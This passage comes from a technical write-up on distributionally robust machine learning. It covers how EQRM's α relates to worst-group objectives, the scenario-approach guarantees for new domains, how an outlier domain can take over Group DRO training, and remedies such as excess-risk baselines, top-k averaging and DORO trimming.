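EQRM's success is little evidence about α = 0.5, because the search behind the table's results covered only much higher values. Eastwood and colleagues tried five, from $1-e^{-100}$ to $1-e^{-1000}$. By their approximation $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) \approx \sqrt{-2\ln(1-\alpha)}$, the weights in the Gaussian objective are 10.5 and −9.5 at the lowest of these values and about 32 and −31 at the highest. In the ideal problem, all five values have the same solution, the shape-only predictor, so the choice between them can matter only through the optimisation, and EQRM ran for only about 200 steps after the pretraining.

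They also chose the settings for every method on validation data from the test domain, which they call "not ideal" but hard to avoid on this dataset. In the ideal figures for the training domains, the colour-follower beats the shape-follower by 85% to 75% on average and by 80% to 75% on the worse domain, so any selection by training-domain accuracy would pick the wrong one. Choosing the shape-follower requires either knowing in advance that colour is unreliable or looking at the test domain.

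An α that works here could be a poor choice elsewhere. Jalaldoust and colleagues' simulated problem also has two source domains. Of the two classifiers already described, one has source errors of 1% and 4%, and the other has 3% and 5%. They also consider a third classifier, which uses only the direct causes of the label and has an error of 20% in all three domains.

Applied to the three classifiers' source errors, the Gaussian objective selects the first for every α from 0.5 to about 0.983. Above that it selects the second, which is by far the best on the target, with an error of 4%, until α is within about $10^{-29}$ of 1, where it selects the third. All five values from the coloured-digit search are in that last range, so they would select the third classifier, which has a target error of 20%.

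### More than two domains

With two domains, the median of a smoothed estimate equals the mean, and a single α makes the objective equal the maximum for every predictor. Neither holds with more than two domains.

In the five-domain example, the worst-group objective is the maximum risk, 0.90. The 0.5-quantile is much lower, at 0.30 for the raw estimate, 0.40 for the Gaussian and about 0.35 for the default kernel.

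The Gaussian quantile equals the maximum when $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ equals the number of standard deviations between the largest risk and the mean. For the uneven predictor that number is 1.75, so the matching α is 0.96. But it depends on the pattern of the risks. It is highest, at $(m-1)/\sqrt m$, when one domain is bad and the others are equal. It is lowest, at $1/\sqrt m$, when one domain is easy and the others are equal. (For two domains both expressions are $1/\sqrt 2$, which is why one α was enough.)

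| Objective | α that gives the maximum, two domains | α that gives the maximum, five domains |
|---|---|---|
| Raw quantile | any above 0.5 | any above 0.8 |
| Gaussian quantile | 0.76 | from 0.67 to 0.96, depending on the risks |
| Kernel quantile, default bandwidth | 0.72 | depends on the risks; 0.90 for the uneven predictor |
| Superquantile | 0.5 or above | 0.8 or above |

A fixed α in the Gaussian objective therefore scores some predictors above their maximum risk and others below it. At α = 0.96, the uneven predictor scores 0.90, which is its maximum. A predictor with risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 scores 0.32, slightly above its maximum. To get the worst-group objective, it is better to minimise the maximum directly, or to use the superquantile with α at or above $1 - 1/m$, than to look for the right α in EQRM.

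### The largest training risk as a quantile

So far we have compared two formulas applied to the same list of risks. We can also ask how often the risk on a new domain will be no higher than the largest training risk.

If the predictor doesn't depend on the training domains, and all domains are independent draws from one distribution, then the training domains and a new domain are interchangeable. The risk on the new domain therefore exceeds the largest of $m$ training risks with probability at most $1/(m+1)$, and exactly $1/(m+1)$ if ties can't occur. For five training domains, this probability is 1/6.

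The maximum therefore acts like a quantile at level $m/(m+1)$, which is 0.67 for two domains, 0.83 for five and 0.996 for the 243 training traps of iWildCam. With two domains, the Gaussian estimate puts 24% of the probability above the larger risk, but the true share averages 33%, so even this smoothed estimate is somewhat optimistic.

These levels are averages over many possible sets of training domains. Any particular set may be luckier or unluckier. The chance that more than a share ε of all domains exceeds the largest of the $m$ risks is

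$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

if the risk distribution has no ties. With five domains, there is a 59% chance that more than a tenth of all domains are worse than the worst one in the sample. To be 95% confident about the share, we would have to allow for 45%. With 243 domains, an allowance of 1.2% is enough.

### What fitting the predictor does to this guarantee

Training breaks the symmetry between training domains and new ones because it adapts the predictor only to the training domains. For example, suppose all labels in a domain are the same number, this number varies between domains, and the predictor must give one value θ for every input. With squared loss, the worst-group solution is the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers seen in training. A new domain then has a higher risk than every training domain exactly when its number falls outside that range.

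The new number is the smallest or largest of the $m+1$ numbers with probability $2/(m+1)$. For five domains this probability is one third, twice the probability for a fixed predictor.

Control engineers have a general theory of this effect, the *scenario approach*. An engineer randomly samples some of the uncertain conditions a design may face, called scenarios, and optimises the design subject to a constraint that must hold in each of them. The theory bounds the probability that the resulting design violates the constraint in a new scenario.

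The ceiling form of the worst-group objective fits this exactly. Each training domain $e$ is a scenario, and its constraint is $R^e(f) \le L$. The violation probability $V$ is the probability that a new domain's risk exceeds the ceiling $L$. The number of variables $d$ is the number of predictor parameters plus one for the ceiling.

The central result is due to Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. If the constraints are convex and the domains are independent draws, then

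$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{m}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{m-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance of fewer than $d$ heads in $m$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. For $d = 1$ this equals $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the formula for a fixed predictor. Campi and Garatti also prove that the bound is exact for problems in which exactly $d$ constraints determine the solution, as in the midpoint example, so no tighter bound holds for all convex problems.

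The proof rests on *support constraints*, those whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with $d$ variables has at most $d$ of them. This also gives the average violation by a counting argument. Put the new domain together with the $m$ old ones and solve the worst-group problem for all $m+1$. If the new domain broke the ceiling, then removing it must change the solution, so it is a support constraint. At most $d$ of the $m+1$ domains are, and each domain is equally likely to be the new one. The average violation probability is therefore at most

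$$\frac{d}{m+1}.$$

A 2009 note, *On the expected probability of constraint violation in sampled convex programs*, uses this kind of counting technique to derive an exact expression for the expected violation.

One of Campi and Garatti's examples is a worst-case regression. They draw 1,650 points at random and find the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains them all. Three numbers describe the strip: its slope, its height and its width. With a probability of about $1-10^{-5}$, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution. If we treat each point as a domain, its risk is its vertical distance from the middle of the strip.

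The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Greater confidence requires few extra scenarios because, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) points out, the sufficient number grows only with the logarithm of $1/\beta$, where β is the probability that the guarantee fails. It grows faster with the number of variables. With ten variables, a violation limit of 5% and β of $10^{-5}$, Campi and Garatti need 581 scenarios. For the average violation on the 243 camera traps to stay below 10%, a linear model could have at most 23 parameters.

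Carè, Garatti and Campi (2011), in *Randomized min-max optimization*, extend the analysis of convex problems from the highest observed cost to the lower ones, and study how likely a new case is to exceed each of them. Carè and Campi (2015), in *Scenario min-max optimization and the risk of empirical costs*, show that these probabilities jointly follow an ordered Dirichlet distribution, whatever distribution the cases come from. With many domains and few parameters, someone could therefore train with the worst-group objective and still report a less extreme risk level, such as the tenth-highest training risk, along with how often new domains will exceed it.

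### Why the bound is empty for large networks

If a predictor has at least as many parameters as there are training domains, then $d$ is greater than $m$. Getting fewer than $d$ heads in $m$ tosses is then certain, so the bound reduces to the trivial fact that a probability is at most 1. With five hospitals, this happens once the predictor has five parameters.

The network for the coloured digits has 390 × 390 = 152,100 weights between its two hidden layers alone, and it had two training domains. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) gives a simple sufficient number of scenarios for $n$ variables:

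$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac1\beta + n\right).$$

For those weights, a violation limit of 10% and 95% confidence, that is about three million domains.

Even three million wouldn't be enough in theory, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. Without convexity, the number of support constraints can exceed the number of variables. Suppose we want the smallest number $x$ between 0 and 1, and five constraints each rule out one interval, the first from 0 up to 0.1, the second from 0.1 up to 0.2, and so on up to 0.5. The solution is 0.5. Removing any one constraint lowers the solution to the start of the interval it ruled out, so this problem has five support constraints but only one variable.

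The parameter count is too crude a measure to settle whether a large network will fail on new domains, so none of this is evidence that it will. A better measure may be the complexity of the solution actually found, which Garatti and Campi study together with the risk in *Risk and Complexity in Scenario Optimization*. They later extended the theory beyond convex problems (Garatti and Campi, 2023). For a worst-group solution, a natural measure of complexity is the number of training domains that would change the solution if left out. With hundreds of domains that number might be small, but finding it would mean retraining the network many times. With five hospitals, probably all five matter, and a bound based on this number would be of little use.

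*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) instead requires the solution to satisfy each sampled constraint by a margin. In its illustration, an ordinary solution satisfies all five sampled constraints but violates 20% of the possible ones, while a solution with a margin violates none. For domains, this would mean keeping the training risks well below the ceiling promised to users, though it is hard to say how far below for a neural network.

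The simplest solution is to keep some domains out of training. The predictor doesn't depend on them, so the formula for a fixed predictor applies again, however many parameters the network has. If 29 held-out domains are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, then with 95% confidence at least 90% of new domains will have a risk no higher than the largest of the 29. The 32 validation traps of iWildCam would be enough, as long as nobody had used them to choose between models.

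## How one outlier domain takes over training, and how to recognise it

Under the worst-group objective, only the domains tied for the highest risk affect the solution. If one domain's risk stays far above the others', that domain alone can determine the predictor, however many domains there are. The outlier may be a domain that needs this attention, or its high risk may come from faulty data, such as images from a broken camera. The objective depends only on the risks, so it treats both cases the same way.

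### Four reasons for a high risk

Some domains have inherently noisier labels. If one hospital receives mostly borderline cases, even careful doctors will disagree about them, and no model can predict the disagreement. In other domains the data are corrupted, for example because somebody attached one camera's labels to another camera's pictures. A domain with few examples can have a high estimated risk by chance. Other domains, such as a camera that takes most of its pictures at night, are hard but learnable, and a larger model or longer training would help.

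Training can therefore reduce only the *excess risk*, which is the predictor's risk on a domain minus the lowest risk attainable there.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, distinguish contamination, which changes the data before training, from distribution shift, which changes the conditions in which people later use the model. Distributionally robust training is meant to handle distribution shift, but it can make contamination more harmful because objectives such as the superquantile give extreme data points more weight.

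Chance alone can make a domain look like an outlier. Suppose a predictor has a true error rate of 10% in each of 100 domains, and we observe 50 examples from each. The average observed error will be close to 10%, but the largest of the 100 will typically be about 22%. That domain is no harder than the rest, and its error on a fresh sample would probably be around 10%. With 1,000 examples per domain, the largest observed error would be only about 12%.

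Domains in real datasets can have far fewer examples than that. OGB-MolPCBA, a molecule-classification benchmark, averages 3.6 molecules per domain. Eastwood and colleagues report that an ERM model's risk was 0.49 at the 0.99-quantile of the 43,793 test domains and 16.04 on the worst one. A single badly misclassified molecule could account for that maximum, although the results don't show whether it did.

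### Ten domains with one outlier

The earlier example of a predictor that must give the same number $\theta$ for every input, with squared loss, also shows how an outlier affects the solution. In nine domains the labels have mean 0 and variance 1, so the risk is $\theta^2 + 1$. In the tenth they have mean 2 and variance 4, so the risk is $(\theta-2)^2 + 4$.

| Objective | Solution $\theta$ | Risk on each of the nine | Risk on the tenth | Mean risk |
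|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw median | 0 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 1.70 |
| ERM | 0.20 | 1.04 | 7.24 | 1.66 |
| Worst-group | 1.75 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 4.06 |

Compared with ERM, the worst-group solution lowers the risk on the tenth domain by 3.18, to a little over half its value under ERM. It raises the risk on each of the other nine domains by 3.02, to almost four times its value under ERM.

As in the earlier two-domain problem, much of this added risk comes from noise that no predictor can remove. If the tenth domain's variance were 1, like the others', the worst-group solution would be $\theta = 1$, with a risk of 2 in every domain.

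The formula $(\theta-2)^2+4$ fits each of the four causes:

- **Noisy labels.** The labels really do have mean 2, and they vary more than elsewhere for reasons that no input could explain.
- **Corrupted data.** The domain is just like the other nine, but a fault has added 3.5 to four labels in every seven.
- **Few samples.** There are only two examples, with labels 0 and 4.
- **A hard domain.** Half of the labels are 0 and half are 4, and a feature that the model doesn't use separates them.

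The training risk is the same function of $\theta$ in all four cases, so any objective built from the domain risks has the same solution in all four. But that solution, 1.75, is more sensible in some cases than in others. With noisy labels, the tenth domain benefits, and it is debatable whether this justifies the higher risk on the other domains. With corrupted data, no domain benefits, because the tenth domain's risk on its correct labels also rises, from 1.04 to 4.06. In the third case, two labels are too few to tell which $\theta$ suits the domain. In the last case, the compromise is unnecessary, because a model that used the missing feature could reduce the tenth domain's risk to zero.

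The effect can be worse in classification. Suppose ten hospitals have similar scans with perfectly predictable diagnoses, but one hospital has swapped the labels "healthy" and "ill". If the scans don't reveal which hospital they come from, ERM gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9. The worst-group solution gives it 0.5, which is no better than guessing in any of the ten hospitals.

Random label errors do less damage than systematic ones. If 20% of one hospital's labels are randomly wrong, the worst-group solution gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.98 under ERM. All the decisions are still correct, so accuracy doesn't reveal the damage, but the cross-entropy risk in the nine clean hospitals rises from 0.02 to 0.22.

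An outlier can do harm even when its best predictor is the same as the other domains'. Suppose all ten domains have mean 0 and supply 50 labels each, but the tenth has variance 10 and the others have variance 1. The worst-group solution is then almost always the average of the tenth domain's 50 labels, which in effect discards the nine cleaner datasets. The sampling error in that average adds about 0.2 to the risk in every domain. ERM averages all 500 labels, so its sampling error adds only about 0.004.

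### How much of the outlier's risk each objective includes

A quantile does not depend on how large the highest risks are, so an outlier should affect it less. Suppose that nine of ten domains have equal risks and the tenth has a higher risk. The table shows how much each objective increases, as a fraction of the gap between the tenth domain's risk and the others.

| Objective | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
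|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (no α) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Maximum (no α) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw quantile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Superquantile | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian EQRM | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Kernel EQRM, default bandwidth | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.27 |

These fractions are also the weights on the tenth domain's gradient in training. In the ten-domain problem, the solution is therefore twice the figure in the table, up to a limit of 1.75, where all the risks are equal. At α = 0.75, for example, the superquantile gives $\theta = 0.8$, Gaussian EQRM 0.63 and kernel EQRM 0.41, while the raw quantile still gives 0.

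The Gaussian figures have a simple formula. With $m$ domains, a gap of $d$ raises the mean by $d/m$ and makes the standard deviation $d/\sqrt m$, so the fraction is

$$\frac1m + \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\sqrt m}.$$

The outlier's weight falls slowly as the number of domains grows. With 243 domains and α = 0.75, it is about 0.05, still more than ten times its weight of 0.004 under ERM.

In kernel EQRM, the outlier also affects the estimate through the default bandwidth, which grows with the standard deviation of the risks and so with the gap between the outlier and the other domains. With ten domains, the bandwidth is 0.21 of the gap. One distant risk therefore widens the small normal distributions around the other nine, which raises any quantile above the median of those nine. The estimated quantile grows without limit as the outlier's risk grows, and at α = 0.99 it is higher than the outlier's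 risk itself.

Silverman's rule avoids most of this problem. Its bandwidth is zero when nine of the ten risks are equal, so its row in the table would match the raw quantile's. In practice the nine risks would differ slightly, and the interquartile range would keep the bandwidth small but positive. A further rise in the outlier's risk would then leave the bandwidth unchanged and, at α = 0.75 or below, barely affect the objective.

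So a quantile resists a single outlier, but EQRM with its default bandwidth only partly does. Research on financial risk has a close parallel, where the quantile is called *value-at-risk* and the superquantile is called CVaR or *expected shortfall*. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) treat risk measurement as two steps: estimating the distribution of losses, then summarising it in one number. They find that CVaR gives a less robust procedure than historical value-at-risk, which takes the quantile of past losses directly.

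Cont and colleagues also find that a risk measure's sensitivity to changes in the data can depend heavily on how one estimates the distribution, as the raw and smoothed quantiles show. They identify a conflict between robustness and subadditivity, the property that the risk of two combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is always subadditive, but value-at-risk is not.

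These results are about measuring a given risk, but training also chooses the predictor that minimises it, which can reverse the conclusion. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* reports that in many simple optimisation problems, minimising value-at-risk generally gives solutions that are not robust, while minimising expected shortfall generally gives robust ones.

In the ten-domain example, a quantile's solution can jump when a single domain changes. At α = 0.9, one outlier has no effect on the raw quantile, and the solution is $\theta = 0$. If one of the other nine domains becomes a second outlier of the same kind, the 0.9-quantile becomes the outliers' risk, and the solution jumps to 1.75. ERM's solution moves only from 0.2 to 0.4. The superquantile's solution at the same α stays at 1.75, but only because the first outlier had already moved it there.

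A quantile therefore resists outliers only if it excludes enough of the highest-risk domains. The raw median of ten risks excludes up to five outliers, but it would also exclude five legitimate domains that are hard.

### Outlier examples in the COMPAS experiments

Most experiments on outliers in robust training concern individual examples rather than whole domains. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods for training without group labels. One method minimises the superquantile of the losses on individual examples, which is the mean loss on a chosen fraction of the worst examples. If the smallest group makes up 5% of the population, the mean loss on the worst 5% of examples is at least as high as the risk of any group, so when it is low, every group's risk is low too. A second method, χ²-DRO, minimises the highest mean loss over a ball of reweighted datasets.

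Zhai and colleagues applied both methods to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. They trained a small neural network and measured its accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both methods were less accurate than ERM on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Because their training and test losses fell steadily, Zhai and colleagues conclude that the optimiser was not the cause.

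To test whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with ERM and removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss. They did this five times, removing 1,000 examples in total. Both robust methods became stable on the remaining 4,049. According to *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a thesis that retells the experiment, they also did better than ERM. The researchers then flipped a random 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. This affected ERM only slightly, but it again made the robust methods unstable and much less accurate.

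The flipped labels are the stronger evidence because we know which data are wrong. Removing a fifth of the examples because a model fits them poorly surely removes some correct ones too, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge. The flips do so much damage because, if a model classified every clean example correctly, all the examples in its worst 20% would be mislabelled.

On COMPAS, the robust methods ended up slightly less accurate than ERM on the worst group. When Zhai and colleagues chose the best model from each run by worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM, 68.2% for the superquantile and 67.3% for χ²-DRO. On CelebA, both robust methods beat ERM on the worst group, with 66.4% and 67.8% against 53.9%, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% to about 83%. Average test accuracy also fluctuated far more during training, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points for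 the superquantile and 8.9 for χ²-DRO, against 0.7 for ERM, so stopping at the wrong moment could give a much less accurate model.

This is only indirect evidence about outlier domains, because domain risks average over examples. Suppose ten domains have 500 examples each, and 50 bad labels each add 4 to their example's loss. If the bad labels are spread evenly, each domain's risk rises by only 0.04. If all 50 are in one domain, its risk rises by 0.4 and the others' don't change. ERM's objective rises by 0.04 in both cases. Training on domain risks should therefore be less sensitive than these methods to scattered errors, but it is still vulnerable to errors concentrated in one domain, such as those from a faulty instrument.

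### Takeover requires a loss that stays high

A large enough network can end the takeover by memorising the outlier domain. It may be able to use details of the scans to identify those from the hospital with reversed labels, and learn the wrong diagnoses for them without changing its predictions elsewhere. The loss on that hospital then falls to nearly zero, and the hospital's weight stops growing.

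A theoretical result from Zhai supports this. It concerns a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss on linearly independent examples, each of which keeps some weight. If the training loss goes to zero and the direction of the coefficients converges, it converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin, whatever the weights, so ERM and Group DRO make the same decisions. For wide neural networks, Zhai shows that a penalty on large parameters can make the final model differ much from ERM's only if the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data.

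The strong penalties and early stopping that let Group DRO improve on ERM also keep the network from fitting bad labels, so the loss on those labels stays high and the outlier domain keeps gaining weight. Memorising the bad labels doesn't solve the problem either, because the network may apply them to new scans that look as if they came from the hospital with the bad labels.

### Signs in a training log

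The most visible sign that one domain has taken over training is a weight near 1. Because Group DRO's weights accumulate past losses, how long a domain's loss stays high matters as much as how high it is. Suppose that one of ten domains always has a loss 3 above the others', the weight step size is 0.1, and all the weights are updated at every step. The domain's weight passes 0.95 after 18 updates. With a constant difference of only 0.05, it passes 0.95 after about 1,030 updates, which is still early in most training runs.

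An outlier domain may have taken over training if its weight remains near 1 and its loss stays flat, well above the others, while the losses on the other domains rise. A high weight alone is not a problem, because a hard domain should receive one for a while. If the extra weight is helping, the domain's loss falls until it reaches the level of other domains.

It helps to track the losses on the other domains even when there is no flat line. In the ten-domain problem, the tenth domain's risk falls from 7.24 to 4.06, and its weight settles at 0.875 instead of 1. Only the rise in risk on the other nine, from 1.04 to 4.06, shows the harm. An ERM run on the same data gives a baseline for all these curves. EQRM doesn't store weights, but one can compute the weight of each domain's gradient at every step and plot it the same way.

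The most direct check is to retrain without the suspected domain. Removing the tenth domain moves the worst-group solution from 1.75 to 0, while removing any one of the other nine leaves it at 1.75. With neural networks, it takes several runs with different random seeds to separate this effect from ordinary variation. A large change shows that the domain controls the result, but not that anything is wrong with the data, because removing a legitimate hard domain would also produce a large change.

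Finding the cause requires looking at the domain itself. Training a model on that domain alone, as Słowik and Bottou advise for every subpopulation, gives a first estimate of how much of the risk is avoidable. The table lists the probable signs of each cause.

| Cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Held-out loss stays high even with more data and a larger model; experts who label the same examples again disagree with each other |
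| Corrupted data | Experts agree with each other but not with the recorded labels; the highest-loss examples include damaged files or mismatched labels |
| Few samples | A model trained on the domain alone fits its examples easily but does badly on new ones; the estimated risk changes a lot with a fresh sample |
| A hard domain | Held-out loss falls with a larger model, better features or longer training |

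More than one cause may be present, and these checks are all less reliable when the domain is small. It is particularly hard to tell noisy labels from corrupted ones using loss curves, because in both cases training can reduce the remaining loss only by memorisation. Having an expert relabel 50 of the domain's examples would probably be more informative than another training run.

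## Treating an outlier domain without abandoning a hard one

If relabelling shows that a domain's labels are wrong, the best remedy is to correct them. Often nobody can do that, or the cause of the high risk stays unclear, but one can still change the objective. The ten-domain problem is a convenient test for such changes. Its predictor gives the same number $\theta$ for every input, and its risk is $\theta^2+1$ in nine domains and $(\theta-2)^2+4$ in the tenth. The worst-group solution is $\theta = 1.75$, where every domain has a risk of 4.06.

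### Subtracting a baseline from each risk

The mildest change keeps the maximum but subtracts a constant $r_e$ from each domain's risk:

$$\min_f \max_e \big[R^e(f) - r_e\big].$$

Arjovsky and colleagues allow such constants, and Zhang and colleagues note that they can stop a single domain from dominating the maximum. Everything then depends on how one chooses them. In the ten-domain problem, let $b$ be the tenth domain's baseline minus that of the others. For $b$ between −1 and 7, the solution is

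$$\theta = \frac{7-b}{4}.$$

With no baselines this is 1.75. If each baseline is the lowest risk attainable in that domain, the baselines are 1 and 4, so $b = 3$ and $\theta = 1$, with risks of 2 and 5. If each baseline is instead the risk of always predicting zero, as in the explained variance of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, then $b = 7$ and $\theta = 0$, as if the tenth domain were absent. (The allowance that Sagawa and colleagues add for small groups is a baseline with the opposite sign, so it would give a small outlier domain even more influence.)

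The most common choice is the lowest attainable risk, which turns the objective into the largest excess risk. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call excess risk *regret* and use a small example to show why it can be the better measure. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The choice is between predicting 0.3 and 0.6, with squared loss.

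| Prediction | Risk, constant | Risk, coin flip | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better estimate overall. The worst-group objective selects 0.6 because it compares 0.26 with 0.29, each of which includes 0.25 of noise from the coin.

If a predictor's excess risk is within some limit, say 1, in every training domain, it is also within that limit on any mixture of them, because the lowest risk attainable on a mixture is at least the weighted average of the lowest risks attainable on its parts.

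But minimax regret can also select a poor predictor, as Agarwal and Zhang show with a second example. Predictor A has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, predictor B has risks just above 0.5 and 0.4, and a third predictor has risks of 0 and 1. The lowest risks on the two distributions are 0 and 0.4. A's largest regret is 0.5 and B's is just above 0.5, so minimax regret selects A. The worst-group objective selects B, whose risk is barely higher than A's on the first distribution and less than half of A's on the second. Minimax regret fails here because the third predictor's risk on the first distribution is far lower than any acceptable compromise can achieve. Agarwal and Zhang think this can happen in practice when the best predictors for different distributions vary greatly, perhaps because they overfit.

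Excess risk does not help against systematic label errors. In the example of ten hospitals with perfectly predictable diagnoses, one of which has swapped its labels, a predictor trained on that hospital alone would learn the swapped labels and reach a risk of zero. All ten baselines are then zero, so subtracting them changes nothing, and the solution still gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.5. Excess risk does help against random errors. If 20% of one hospital's labels are randomly wrong, its baseline is about 0.50, and minimising the largest excess risk gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.92, up from 0.8 without baselines. The risk in the nine clean hospitals falls from 0.22 to 0.08.

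A softer version minimises the pooled risk while keeping every domain's excess risk within a limit. Agarwal and Zhang read invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, as one such problem. In the ten-domain problem, a limit of 2.25 gives $\theta = 0.5$, with risks of 1.25 and 6.25. Any limit below 1 is impossible to meet. The advantage of this version is that someone can state the limit in advance and defend it.

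### Estimating the lowest attainable risk

Nobody knows the lowest attainable risks, so the baselines are estimates. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves a full ERM problem at each iteration, which is too slow for large datasets. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for convex risks that needs less computation. The method first trains a separate predictor on each domain for $T$ steps, then measures its risk on $T$ fresh examples, and finally runs a Group DRO-style algorithm on the risks minus these estimates. With $m$ domains this takes $3mT$ examples, and the error shrinks as $\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$, close to the best possible rate.

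This requires fixing $T$ beforehand, though, and gives no usable predictor until the last stage. Their second method therefore trains the $m$ separate predictors alongside the shared one. At each step it draws an example from every domain and subtracts the separate predictor's loss on that example from the shared predictor's loss. Early in training the separate predictors are poor, so the differences understate the excess risk, but Zhang and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks fast enough to leave the convergence rate nearly unchanged.

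If every estimated baseline is within $\delta$ of the true one, the solution's largest excess risk is within $2\delta$ of the best possible. This is reassuring for large domains, but a small domain's baseline can be estimated too low or too high. A network can memorise a domain with ten examples, so a baseline taken from its training loss would be near zero, which brings back the original problem. A baseline from held-out examples would probably be too high, because ten examples are too few to train a good predictor, and the domain would then get too little weight. Estimating baselines with neural networks also takes considerable compute, since iWildCam's training set would require 243 extra networks.

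The attainable risk also depends on the model. In the version of the ten-domain problem where the tenth domain is hard, an unused feature could reduce that domain's risk to zero. Subtracting a baseline of 4 treats all of this avoidable risk as noise.

### Averaging the worst few domains

A second remedy needs no extra predictors. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on faster algorithms for Group DRO, replace the largest risk by the average of the $k$ largest:

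$$\min_f \max_{|I|=k} \frac1k \sum_{e\in I} R^e(f).$$

This is the superquantile at $\alpha = 1 - k/m$, which caps each domain's weight at $1/k$. The only change to training is to project the updated weights onto the set that respects the cap. Zhang and colleagues also have a version that picks $k$ domains at each step, each with a probability proportional to its weight, and draws one example from each.

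They illustrate the method with 16 distributions that produce only zeros and ones. The probability of a one is 0.5 in the first and runs from 0.86 to 1 in the others, and the predictor is again a single number with squared loss. The worst-group solution is 0.5, while minimising the average risk over the worst five distributions gives 0.8. Compared with 0.5, a prediction of 0.8 raises the risk on the first distribution by 0.09 and lowers the average risk on the other fifteen by 0.168. A prediction of 0.5 favours neither value and has a risk of exactly 0.25 on any set of zeros and ones.

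In the ten-domain problem, minimising the average over the worst two domains also gives $\theta = 1$. For the worst $k$ domains, with $k \geq 2$, the solution is $2/k$, which reaches ERM's 0.2 at $k = 10$. The solution at $k = 2$ matches the excess-risk solution only because there is one outlier. If another of the nine domains became an outlier of the same kind, the two outliers would be the worst two domains, and the worst-two solution would return to 1.75, while the excess-risk solution would still be 1.

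So $k$ should be well above the number of suspected outliers, but each increase also weakens the protection for hard domains with sound data. An outlier among the worst $k$ still has weight $1/k$, however bad its data, so the method limits the damage but doesn't remove it. With the swapped labels, the solution gives the correct diagnosis a probability of $(k-1)/k$, which is only $1/2$ at $k = 2$.

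### Discarding examples

Only discarding removes it altogether. DORO, the method that Zhai and colleagues developed after their experiments on COMPAS, does this for individual examples. It assumes that a share $\tau$ of the training distribution is contaminated:

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\tau)P + \tau\tilde P.$$

$P$ is the clean distribution and $\tilde P$ can be anything. Since neither is known, DORO minimises the robust risk $\mathcal R$, for example the superquantile of the losses, on the most favourable candidate for the clean part:

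$$\min_f \inf_{P'} \big\{\mathcal R(f;P') : P_{\text{train}} = (1-\tau)P' + \tau\tilde P' \text{ for some } \tilde P'\big\}.$$

The most favourable candidate leaves out the examples with the highest losses. In a batch of 200 with $\tau = 0.01$, the algorithm therefore sorts the losses, drops the top two, and computes the robust risk on the remaining 198. If that risk is the mean of the worst tenth, about 20 examples determine the step. The algorithm repeats this selection for every batch, so an example it dropped early can return once the model fits it better, which couldn't happen if examples were removed before training.

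The table gives test accuracy on the worst group in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | Superquantile | Superquantile with DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DRO with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO raised worst-group accuracy in every case, though the gain for χ²-DRO on CelebA is well within the spread between runs. Zhai and colleagues state that DORO consistently improves average accuracy too, but on CelebA it lowered the average for χ²-DRO from 83.9% to 82.2%. DORO also made training much steadier, and on CelebA it reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy over the course of training from 11.5 to 4.0 points for the superquantile and from 8.9 to 1.6 for χ²-DRO.

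These results depend on a validation set with group labels, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose the model and settings. They tried several ways of choosing without group labels and found none satisfactory.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at a trimming share of $\tau = 0.005$ and fell when $\tau$ became too large. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of the data is noise. But the smallest of their 16 groups makes up only about 0.8% of the data, so a trimming share of 1% is enough to discard every member of it. Nothing in the algorithm prevents this if that group has the highest losses.

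Their theory gives little protection at these sizes. They prove that if the loss has second moment at most $\sigma^2$, and the smallest group has share $s$ of the population, then the worst-group risk on clean data is at most three times the larger of the DORO risk and

$$\frac{\sigma}{s}\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}}.$$

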